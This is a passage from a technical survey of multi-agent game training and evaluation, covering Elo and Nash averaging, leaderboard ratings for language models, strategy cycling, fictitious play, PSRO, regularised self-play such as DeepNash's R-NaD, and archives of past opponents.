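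Training such attackers takes a lot of computation. For chess and Go, it took a day on 68 of Google's specialised AI chips. In Leduc poker, the method took 150 seconds to find what an exact calculation finds in 30 microseconds, so it is worth using only where the exact calculation is impossible.

Low exploitability is even harder to interpret with more than two players. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) discusses this problem in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. Copies of an agent could all play a fixed sequence of moves and unite against anyone who deviates. An attacker would then gain little, even if the agent were bad at the game.

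### How copies distort Elo ratings

Developers more often report an Elo rating, but Elo can't represent cycles like rock, paper, scissors. Its ratings also depend on how many copies of each strategy are in the pool.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents called rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, each in 99% of games. With one agent of each type, all three have equal Elo ratings, say 1,000. If a second paper agent joins and every pair plays equally often, scissors rises to about 1,090 because it has another opponent it can beat, and rock falls to about 910 because it has another opponent that beats it. Elo now gives scissors a 74% chance against rock, although scissors wins only 1% of their games.

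Training populations and leagues contain many near-copies, so an agent's rating can rise because the pool has gained more opponents of a kind it already beat. A training system that uses ratings to decide which agents to copy, as DeepMind's capture-the-flag system did, may then favour an agent that has not improved.

*Multidimensional Elo*, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, handles cycles better by giving each player extra numbers that describe its place in them. It predicted the win rate between the two AlphaGo versions that ordinary Elo had ranked in the wrong order to within two percentage points. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that copies of a player can still distort these ratings.

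### Nash averaging

To deal with copies, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*. It treats the table of results as a new game in which two imaginary players each choose an agent from the pool, or a mixture of agents, to compete for them. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each win rate p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match and positive for the favourite.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of the new game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly over the agents.
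3. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that equilibrium mixture.

With one rock, one paper and one scissors agent, the mixture gives each a weight of 1/3, and all three are rated 0. Adding a second paper agent gives each paper agent a weight of 1/6 and leaves every rating at 0. If one agent is better than all the others, it gets all the weight, and the method rates every agent by how well it does against that one.

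However, the ratings can change abruptly. Suppose A beats B in 82% of their games, B beats C in 82%, and A and C are almost even. If C is slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all are rated 0. If A is slightly ahead of C, A gets all the weight and B's rating drops to −1.5, though B's results haven't changed. With a limited number of games, chance could determine which of these ratings B gets.

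Nash averaging also rates agents only against the pool it is given. If every agent in the pool has the same weakness, the ratings won't show it, so a high Nash average is not proof of global progress.

The method can also be used on collections of tasks, where the second imaginary player chooses tasks instead of agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* warns that the equilibrium may then put all its weight on a few tasks and ignore most of the data. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to weight the tasks differently.

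### Rating language models

Public leaderboards for language models have the same problems. On Chatbot Arena, for example, users submit prompts and compare the answers of two models, and the site turns these comparisons into ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo uses only who won and ignores the task. Anyone can submit similar prompts many times, so a model's rating depends partly on which prompts are common.

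Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this effect with 17 models and 500 prompts. They added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 additions, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under their equilibrium-based rating even after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers, so its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model, but the comparison between the two rating methods doesn't depend on whether it was.

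They also simulated developers pursuing a rating. Each simulated model had a level in each of several skills, and the highest-rated candidate became the next model. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most. Under the equilibrium rating, they improved across different skills. The simulation shows what Elo rewards, but it doesn't show how real companies respond to it.

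Nash averaging doesn't fit this setting because it covers only two-player zero-sum games. Liu, Gemp and colleagues use a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses prompts, getting a higher reward when the models' answers differ in quality. Such games can have many equilibria that lead to different ratings. The method picks one using a measure of variety that counts identical prompts or models as one, so exact copies have no effect and near-copies have a limited effect.

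*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids picking an equilibrium. It uses *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which a coordinator draws a joint choice for all the players, and no player would gain by committing beforehand to a choice of its own. A model's rating is how much a player would lose, on average, by always choosing that model instead of following the coordinator. Many equilibria may qualify, so the algorithm looks for those in which players lose the most by deviating. These all give the same ratings, and adding copies of a model doesn't change them. The paper supports the method mainly by proving such properties, since there is no agreed measure of how good a rating is.

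Ignoring copies isn't always desirable. If 60% of users ask for help with code, a rating that gives code 60% of the weight reflects what users need, and a rating that ignores copies may not. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* makes this objection to Nash averaging, under which repeating a task can't mark it as important because repetition has no effect.

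## Strategy cycling

An agent is *cycling* when it keeps beating its latest opponent but returns to strategies it abandoned earlier. This can happen only in a non-transitive game. In a transitive game, each strategy that beats its predecessor ranks above all the earlier ones, so an earlier strategy cannot beat the latest opponent.

Forgetting can look like strategy cycling but has a different cause. Suppose a chess network trains for a long time against opponents that never reach an endgame, and then loses to an older opponent that does, which it used to beat. Better training could have preserved both skills. A player who switches from scissors to rock also starts losing to paper, but that loss follows from the rules of the game, so more training can't prevent it. Forgetting can therefore happen in any game, while cycling can happen even if the player forgets nothing.

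### Answering the latest opponent, or all of them

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play, and each version is the best response to the one before. If the first version always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again, even though each new version wins all its games against its predecessor.

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, makes each version the best response to the average of all earlier versions. Suppose the first version again plays rock, and the agent keeps its current move if two moves are equally good. Paper is the best response for the next three versions, until the history contains enough paper that scissors does better. Scissors then stays best for six versions.

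| Versions so far | Latest run | Rocks, papers, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 papers | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 9 rocks | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 12 papers | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 15 scissors | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 |

The latest version never converges, but the average of the versions keeps approaching the equilibrium of one third each. After 976 versions, the average has an exploitability of 0.027. The average converges to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but it can fail to converge in other games.

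Convergence is slow. In this example, ten times as many versions reduce exploitability only to about a third of its earlier value. The result is also a mixture of strategies rather than a single one, so a developer using neural networks must either store the old versions and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate their average.

### Predators and prey that went in circles

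In *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) observed cycling in two populations of simulated wheeled robots, predators and prey. The predator had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast but had only infrared sensors with a range of 3 to 4 centimetres. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey scored 1. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations, and every robot was tested against the best opponents of the previous ten generations.

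Each side alternated between two kinds of strategy:

- A predator that chases can catch a prey that waits by a wall.
- A prey that drives around fast can outrun a chasing predator.
- A predator that stays in one area and ambushes can catch a fast prey when it comes close.
- A prey that waits never comes close to an ambushing predator, so chasing becomes useful again.

In the best of ten runs, the prey adopted fast driving in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. The predators began using ambushes in generation 10, gave them up after 28 generations and returned to them in generation 57. A master tournament showed that, averaged across the ten runs, neither side had improved. Testing against the previous ten generations had not helped, since fast driving was absent for about twice that long.

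One prey strategy might have ended the cycle. Some prey circled slowly until they detected a predator and then fled fast, which could work against both kinds of predator. Nolfi and Floreano suspect that this worked less well against each kind than the strategy specialised for it. Selection replaced it with whichever specialised strategy suited the current predators.

Drawing opponents from an archive of all earlier generations made the strategies more stable, and both sides improved. Giving the prey a wide-angle camera had the same effect, even though opponents were chosen as before, because the prey could then refine its escape instead of switching to a different one. Cycling therefore depends on what the agents can sense and do, as well as on who they play. Nolfi and Floreano doubt that any method can eliminate it completely. A similar cycle could arise in proposer-solver training if the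 proposer switches between question types as the prey switches between strategies.

### Separating skill from cycles

Most games have both differences in skill and cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed that every table of results in such a game is the sum of two parts. The *transitive part* contains only differences between players' ratings. In the *cyclic part*, each player's wins and losses cancel out. The calculation takes three steps:

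1. Average each player's row to get its rating.
2. Subtract one player's rating from another's to get the transitive part of their result.
3. Subtract the transitive part from the actual result to get the cyclic part.

The table below does this for three agents whose average scores can range from −1 to +1. Each cell gives the result, then its transitive and cyclic parts.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
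|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 = 0.2 + 0.5 | −0.1 = 0.4 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.7 = −0.2 − 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 = 0.2 + 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 = −0.4 + 0.5 | −0.7 = −0.2 − 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |

The cyclic parts are a game of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.5. A has the highest rating but narrowly loses to C, so an agent that always plays the best response to its latest opponent goes from A to C to B and back to A. If the stakes were 0.3, A would beat C by 0.1 and B by 0.5, and the agent would stop at A. So a game with a cyclic part does not cause cycling if differences in skill outweigh that part.

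The size of the cyclic part depends on which agents are in the table, because adding copies of an agent changes the row averages. It also depends on whether results are measured in win probabilities or log-odds. For example, if A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time and A beats C 91% of the time, the results fit Elo's formula exactly. They have a cyclic part of about 0.04 in win probabilities but none in log-odds.

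### The spinning top

Cycles may be more common at some levels of skill than at others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy share this shape. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to almost everything, and wide in the middle because there are many styles of play, each with its own weaknesses. It narrows again at high skill, where style matters less.

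"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that many games contain enormous cycles. Two programs can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is playing, then win or lose on purpose according to an agreed table. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits this way before the result is fixed, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies. Nobody would play like this, and the proof doesn't show how often a learning agent would meet such a cycle, but it does show that designers can't prevent cycling by listing all the cycles in advance.

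Czarnecki and colleagues work out how large a population should be by imagining a game whose strategies form layers. Every strategy beats all those in lower layers, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose rock, paper and scissors make up one layer, and a strategy X above them beats all three. The population replaces a member only with a strategy that beats every current member. A population of one can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. If the population contains rock and paper, the next strategy it adds must be X, because scissors loses to rock.

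A population always advances if it is at least as large as its current layer, but one that starts below the widest layer must match that layer's size. This suggests that agents of middling skill need the largest populations and that stronger agents need fewer opponents. An agent that starts by imitating human experts, or that searches ahead, may skip many of the wide middle layers. Czarnecki and colleagues also use this result to explain why AlphaStar's exploiters helped, since the exploiters added different styles of play. But measuring the layers of a real game would require solving it, so a developer can't use the result to decide how many agents to keep.

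"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" found the expected spinning-top shape in all nine games it tested: noughts and crosses and its reverse, Connect Four, StarCraft II, and small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor. For every game except StarCraft II, it used about 1,000 agents based on search programs of different strengths. It then simulated a learner that replaced the oldest member of its population with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment.

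The evidence has several weaknesses. The Go, Hex and Quoridor boards were only three or four squares wide. The researchers also added agents that tried to lose, to find the low-skill end of the spinning top. The 900 StarCraft agents came from AlphaStar's league, which trained later agents to beat earlier ones, so their results may reflect the league's training more than StarCraft itself.

Some games don't fit the pattern. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their resources among several areas, and whoever sends more to an area wins it. Stronger play requires mixing more strategies, so the shape widens towards the top. A tiny version of poker looked similar. Therefore, in games where players choose simultaneously or hide information, they may keep cycling between strategies even as they become more skilled.

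Human games provide evidence of cycles in full-sized board games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in every year of online games it examined, with the most cycles between about 1300 and 1700 Elo. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in Chinese chess. However, networks in training may pass through strategies that no human would try.

### Policy-space response oracles

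*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a general method for training against a growing population. An oracle here is any procedure, usually reinforcement learning, that finds a best response.

1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average results in a table.
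3. Use the table to give each policy a probability, for instance by finding the table's Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with rock and add paper. Paper is then the equilibrium of the two-move table, so the method adds scissors, the best response to it. The equilibrium of the full table plays each move a third of the time. No strategy can beat this mixture, so the method stops. PSRO needs three policies to find the exact equilibrium, whereas fictitious play was still approaching it after 976.

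Plain self-play and fictitious play are special cases of PSRO that use different weights in step 3. With equilibrium weights, PSRO becomes an older method, *double oracle*. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, because each round either adds a strategy or shows that none would help, and there are only finitely many to add. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it has to add them all.

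Neural networks weaken this guarantee. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and may not find a good best response. An improvement may therefore still exist when training finds none. Filling the table also takes a lot of computation. With 50 policies per player, two players need 2,500 entries and five players need more than 300 million. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports that the games played to fill the table use more computation than any other part of the method.

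Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO on Leduc poker. At first, it reduced exploitability faster than *neural fictitious self-play*, which trains a network to imitate the average of its past play. PSRO's exploitability then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play became the less exploitable of the two. They suggest that PSRO mixes too coarsely because it picks a complete policy at the start of each game, while neural fictitious self-play can learn to randomise individual decisions. However, PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents.

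Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in Colonel Blotto, giving each the same number of training rounds. Equilibrium weights and equal weights worked about equally well, and both did far better than the final agent from self-play. But the full population of agents that self-play had produced slightly outperformed both. In this game at least, keeping the old agents mattered more than choosing their weights.

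Their own variant did better than all of these. It trains each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beats or ties, which produces more varied specialists. Training against the equilibrium mixture can stall once the population contains an equilibrium of the whole game, because no new agent can beat that equilibrium. The agents may then miss useful ways of exploiting weaker opponents.

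*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's equilibrium guarantees don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. With more players there can be several equilibria, and a strategy from one may do badly against opponents playing strategies from another. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) uses correlated equilibria instead, which work for any number of players but rely on a coordinator.

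### Pulling the agent towards a reference policy

Another approach keeps a single agent and changes how it learns. In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the probabilities of the three moves circle around one third each without settling there. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that most classical guarantees for self-play concern the policy averaged over training, and that with many standard algorithms the latest policy fails to converge. *Regularisation* adds a pull towards a reference policy, which can make the probabilities spiral inward instead of circling.

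DeepMind used this method for DeepNash, its program for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, seeing where the opposing pieces are but not what they are. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with *Regularised Nash Dynamics*, or R-NaD. The method starts by changing the reward. If a player chooses action a and the opponent chooses action b, the player's reward becomes

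r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π_opp(b) / π_opp,ref(b))

Here r is the original reward, π(a) is the probability of the player's action under its current policy, and π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference policy. The terms marked "opp" are the corresponding quantities for the opponent. A player loses reward for an action it now chooses more often than the reference policy did, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. η sets how strongly this pulls each player toward the reference policy.

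The agent then learns in this changed game until its policy settles. The settled policy becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so the equilibrium is 50% heads for both. Perolat and colleagues start both players' reference policies at 99.9% heads, with η = 0.2. Learning settles at 89.6% heads for the first player and 26.3% for the second. When those policies become the next references, learning settles at 47% and 39%, and another round gives 48% and 50%.

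R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games small enough to write as a table. The proof assumes exact rewards and smooth, continuous learning, under which a measure of distance from the policy that learning settles on can only decrease. DeepNash doesn't meet these assumptions. Its network estimates the value of positions from sampled games, and its reference policy changes after a fixed number of steps, whether or not learning has settled. The network also gave small probabilities to bad moves, which DeepNash occasionally played, so the developers added steps to filter out unlikely moves.

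DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert humans on the Gravon website, which put it third among the site's players. It also won over 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. Its exploitability is unknown, because finding a best response in Stratego is computationally infeasible.

### From DeepNash to simpler self-play

The related method *magnetic mirror descent* keeps the policy close to both a reference policy, called the magnet, and its own previous version. The magnet is often a fixed policy that gives every action the same probability. *NashDreamer* (2026) explains that staying close to such a magnet amounts to a bonus for playing randomly. The agent then ends up near an equilibrium but not at it, and it favors better actions without always choosing the best.

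A stronger pull speeds up convergence but makes the result less accurate. *The Harder Path* (2026) gives an upper bound on the resulting exploitability that is proportional to the strength of the pull. Rock-paper-scissors has no such error because its equilibrium already gives every move the same probability.

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach such a shifted equilibrium through self-play in games with hidden information. Policy gradients are the standard way to train a network by reinforcement learning. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games and guarantees that some policy during training, not necessarily the last, comes close to the equilibrium.

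To get both speed and accuracy, developers can weaken the pull during training. Ataraxos, a later Stratego program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), starts with strong regularisation and large updates and reduces both over time. It has a network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, and it searches ahead before moving. Training cost a few thousand dollars. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes Ataraxos's play as superhuman. According to *NashDreamer*, there is no known proof that magnetic mirror descent converges when the pull weakens or the magnet changes.

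The reference can also be a running average of the agent's own past policies. *GARIP* (2026) proves that training with this reference converges from starting points near the equilibrium, and conjectures that it also converges from further away. With conventional settings, training collapsed in none of 40 runs with the running average, compared with 10 of 40 with R-NaD's periodic snapshots. Over the full range of settings, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. The running average helped only in games where plain self-play cycled.

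Elaborate remedies for cycling may be unnecessary in many games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 7,000 training runs on five games for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. Methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation did not outperform generic policy gradients. Policy gradients commonly include a bonus for randomness, which acts as a fixed magnet, so these results don't show that self-play works without regularisation.

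Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, rewarding only wins and losses. Training used plain policy-gradient self-play and took seven days on four GPUs. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. A network using a running average of the parameters consistently played better than the latest network.

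Most proofs about regularised learning cover only two players. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* extends convergence of the latest policy to some games with more players, in which each pair plays a separate game and all payoffs sum to zero. Few multiplayer board games have this structure.

### Keeping an equilibrium in an evolving population

A co-evolutionary algorithm can find an equilibrium and then lose it through mutation. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, worked out how much mutation causes this loss. They study two populations, called predators and prey, and equilibria that are *strict*, meaning that a player who switches strategy does worse. An algorithm is stable at a share γ if, once that share of all predator-prey pairs is at the equilibrium, the share almost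 certainly stays at or above γ for a time that grows exponentially with the population size.

Stability depends on q, the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. If q is below γ, no selection method is stable in large strategy spaces, because mutation destroys copies of the equilibrium faster than selection can replace them.

For one algorithm, they found an exact threshold for games with a single strict equilibrium. The algorithm draws two predator-prey pairs at random. It keeps the first pair if neither member would be outscored by its counterpart from the second pair against the same opponent, and otherwise keeps the second. This is stable in all such games if

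q > 1 / (3√γ − 2γ)²

For γ = 0.5, mutation must leave at least 80% of pairs unchanged, and the requirement is never lower than 79% for any γ. If each strategy is a long string of bits, 79% corresponds to changing about 0.12 bits per individual on average. A common default is one bit per individual, which leaves only about 14% of pairs unchanged. When fewer than 25% of pairs stay unchanged, this algorithm soon loses almost every copy of the equilibrium. At γ = 0.25 or less, the formula can't guarantee that a single newly found copy will spread, because it would require q to exceed 1, which is impossible.

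Benford and Lehre tested two algorithms on three games with populations of 10,000. In each case, the boundary between stable and unstable runs lay between their theoretical limits. But the theory covers only strict equilibria, so it doesn't apply to rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium that mixes several moves is never strict, because each of those moves does equally well against it.

Finding an equilibrium in the first place depends on the opponents. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (2025), a second paper by the same researchers, analyses a game with n challenges in sequence. Each challenge has two forms, only one of which appears in any game, and a perfect player must be able to answer both. The paper proves that a co-evolutionary algorithm is likely to find perfect play within a number of games that grows roughly as n². An evolutionary algorithm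 that tests its players only against random opponents almost certainly needs exponentially many games.

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) reduces cycling by scoring individuals partly against a "marker", a reference opponent that changes only when the population meets set conditions. The paper compares this method with PSRO on versions of rock-paper-scissors, measuring how far the final strategy was from equilibrium. With 100 moves, the marker method finished closer, at 0.004 compared with PSRO's 0.012. With 1,000 moves, it finished at 0.011, hardly better than where it had started, while PSRO reached 0.001.

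## Forgetting how to beat earlier opponents

Ficici and Pollack's *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* describes forgetting as losing a trait that the agent later needs. Competitive rewards cause this forgetting because they depend only on the skills that current opponents test.

In an evolutionary algorithm, a mutation that damages an untested skill doesn't lower fitness, so selection doesn't remove it. Suppose such a mutation has a 2% chance of occurring in each generation and nothing repairs the damage. After 100 generations, about 13% of lineages still have the skill. In a neural network, the same parameters serve many skills, so an update that improves play against current opponents can damage other skills. If no game depends on those skills, the agent loses no reward and training doesn't reverse the change.

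A simple transitive game shows how an agent can lose a skill unnoticed. Suppose the player with the higher opening skill wins in the opening. If the two are equal, the game reaches an endgame, and the player with the higher endgame skill wins. Players are therefore ranked by opening skill first and endgame skill second, so there are no cycles. An agent with an opening skill of 3 and an endgame skill of 5 beats an opponent X with 3 and 2. X then drops out of the population, and all the remaining opponents have an opening skill of 2. The agent wins every game in the opening while its endgame skill drifts down to 0. Its win rate stays at 100%, but it would now lose to X.

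### The hall of fame

The obvious remedy is to keep playing against old opponents. *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) uses a *hall of fame*, an archive of the best individual from every generation. New individuals play a sample from the archive as well as current opponents, so losing an old skill lowers their fitness. Rosin and Belew tested the method on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses.

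Rosin and Belew combined the archive with two other techniques. *Competitive fitness sharing* divides the credit for beating an opponent among all the players who beat it. If L_j players beat opponent j, each of them receives 1/L_j, and a player's fitness is the sum over all the opponents it beat. Suppose five players face opponents X, Y and Z:

| Player | Beats | Wins | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
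| A, B, C and D | X and Y | 2 each | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 each |
| E | Z | 1 | 1 |

If fitness were the number of wins, E would be eliminated first, and the population would lose the ability to beat Z. With fitness sharing, E has the highest fitness, and its offspring can spread that ability through the population. But when luck affects results, a weak player can also get full credit for a fluke win over an opponent that no other player beat.

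Fitness sharing protects E only if Z is among the opponents. *Shared sampling* chooses a small but varied set of opponents. The program starts with the individual that beat the most players in the previous generation, then adds the one that did best against the players the first couldn't beat, and so on. If P beat players 1 to 4, Q beat players 1 to 3 and R beat only player 5, the program picks P and then R, although Q won more games than R. With two populations of 200, playing every member of one against every member of the other would take 40,000 games, but playing them against a sample of 20 opponents takes only 4,000.

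Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, evolved networks to play Go on small boards and counted the generations needed to beat gnugo, a rule-based program. It took an average of 7 generations with fitness sharing, shared sampling and a hall of fame all in use. It took 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. Removing the hall of fame made the smallest difference, but such short runs gave the networks little time to forget how to beat earlier opponents. Gnugo was also a weak test, because its programmers had apparently not designed it for such small boards.

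Ficici and Pollack's remedy, *Nash memory*, keeps the useful strategies found so far as a mixture, with probabilities based on a Nash equilibrium, rather than treating all stored champions alike.

### Sampling past versions of a network

Deep-learning systems can build an archive of opponents by saving copies of the network during training. The designer then has to decide how old an opponent can be. Bansal and colleagues compared four limits in simulated sumo. They drew the opponent for version v with equal probability from all versions between δv and v, so with δ = 0.5, version 1,000 trains against versions 500 to 1,000. They trained one agent with each value of δ and then had the four play each other. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three.

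| Training opponents | Two-legged humanoid | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Latest fifth of versions (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Latest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| Entire history (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best window of earlier opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid can't stand and loses within a few steps. Each setting had only one agent, so some of the differences could be due to luck. The test also measures general strength and doesn't directly measure whether each agent could still beat its own earlier versions.

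Past versions of one agent may all fight in a similar way. OpenAI reports that its agents learned to counter specific opponents and failed against new ones, which can happen even if an agent still knows how to beat every earlier opponent. The team therefore trained three policies together, with each facing the current and past versions of all three. For the humanoid, the best of these policies clearly beat the best of three trained separately. For the ant, there was little difference, perhaps because separate runs produced similar ants.

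OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Berner and colleagues added the past versions to prevent what they call "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against anyone else. Each past version i has a quality score q_i, and the program draws it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). Every ten training iterations, the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. When the current agent beats version i, the score changes to

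q_i − 0.01 / (N p_i)

where N is the number of past versions. If version i wins, its score stays the same.

Dividing by p_i corrects for how often the program draws each version. In a fixed pool of 100, the score of a version that always loses drops by an average of 0.01/100 = 0.0001 for every game the agent plays against the pool. After 10,000 games its score is 1 lower, and the program draws it 37% as often as a version that has never lost. Early in training, when the agent improved quickly, this scoring concentrated the games on recent versions. Later the games spread over many more versions.

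Because a score never rises, an old version that starts beating the current agent again gets more games only as the scores of other versions fall. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details of the system without full comparisons, so OpenAI Five's success doesn't show that 20% was the best share of games against old versions.

### The cost of playing old opponents

An agent learns almost nothing from an opponent it always beats. If it expects to win and does, the result equals the baseline, so the advantage that drives the update is zero. Suppose an agent has 1,000 saved versions and always beats the oldest 900. If it samples opponents uniformly from all 1,000, 90% of its games only confirm that it can still beat the old versions. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that past opponents that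 are too strong waste games in the same way.

When training is short, games wasted on past versions may do more harm than forgetting would. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game on a laptop, with 320,000 games each. Agents that trained only against their current selves won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted opponents, compared with 40.6% for agents that trained against saved versions. Patwa used two learning algorithms and three kinds of scripted opponent, and current-self training did better in all six comparisons. But each result comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so a gap of three points could be due to chance. Patwa also thinks past versions might make agents more robust in longer training.

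*Prioritized fictitious self-play* (PFSP), which AlphaStar's league used, reduces the waste by choosing frozen opponents according to how often the learner beats them. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a test environment based on a fighting game, applies PFSP to a single agent, which plays its current self in 80% of games and saved versions in the rest. A saved version that the agent beats with probability x gets a weight of √(1 − x). If there were three saved versions, which the agent beat 99%, 75% and 36% of the time, their weights would be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and they would get 7%, 36% and 57% of the games against saved versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative weight, x(1 − x), which favours even matches and so also avoids opponents the agent hardly ever beats.

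Prioritising makes forgetting harder to notice. Under either formula, an opponent gets a weight of zero if the agent's estimated win rate against it is 100%. The agent then stops playing that opponent, so a later loss of the skill that beat it goes undetected. A designer can avoid this by choosing the opponent for some games uniformly at random from all saved versions. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a simple rule of this kind, giving the latest version a fixed probability and dividing the rest equally among earlier ones.

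The right balance can also change during training. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) first trained simulated badminton players mainly against their most recent versions. Progress levelled off after about three million steps, possibly because the players had adapted to a narrow style. For the next three million steps, Ding drew 70% of opponents from the longer history, with more weight on later versions, and 20% from recent versions. The other 10% were scripted players, included to preserve basic skills.

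Fixed opponents like these can disappear from training unless the designer guarantees them a share of games. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trained agents to play a card game, the pool at first contained only fixed opponents. As the agent's own saved versions joined, PFSP chose the fixed ones less often. Three runs guaranteed the fixed opponents a minimum share of games, and five runs used the same pool without the guarantee. Two language models scored an average of 7.3% against agents trained with the guarantee and 14.8% against agents trained without it. The guarantee seems to have helped against outside opponents, but it did not make agents better at beating other trained agents. In a playoff between 20 trained agents, those from the three runs with the guarantee finished 17.7th on average, and those from the five runs without it finished 14th.

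### When an archive becomes too old

Miconi and Channon warn in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that selection "ossifies" as a hall of fame grows, because old champions make up more and more of the opponents. If ten opponents are drawn at random from 100 champions, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one comes from the latest ten generations. With 1,000 champions, the chance is about one in ten. Selection then does little to reward individuals for countering new strategies, and the population may specialize in beating earlier champions from its own run.

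Nolfi and Floreano's robots sometimes did worse against robots from other runs when they had evolved with an archive of earlier opponents. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) suggests that the archive may have encouraged the robots to settle early on a few kinds of strategy that worked against its members but poorly against others.

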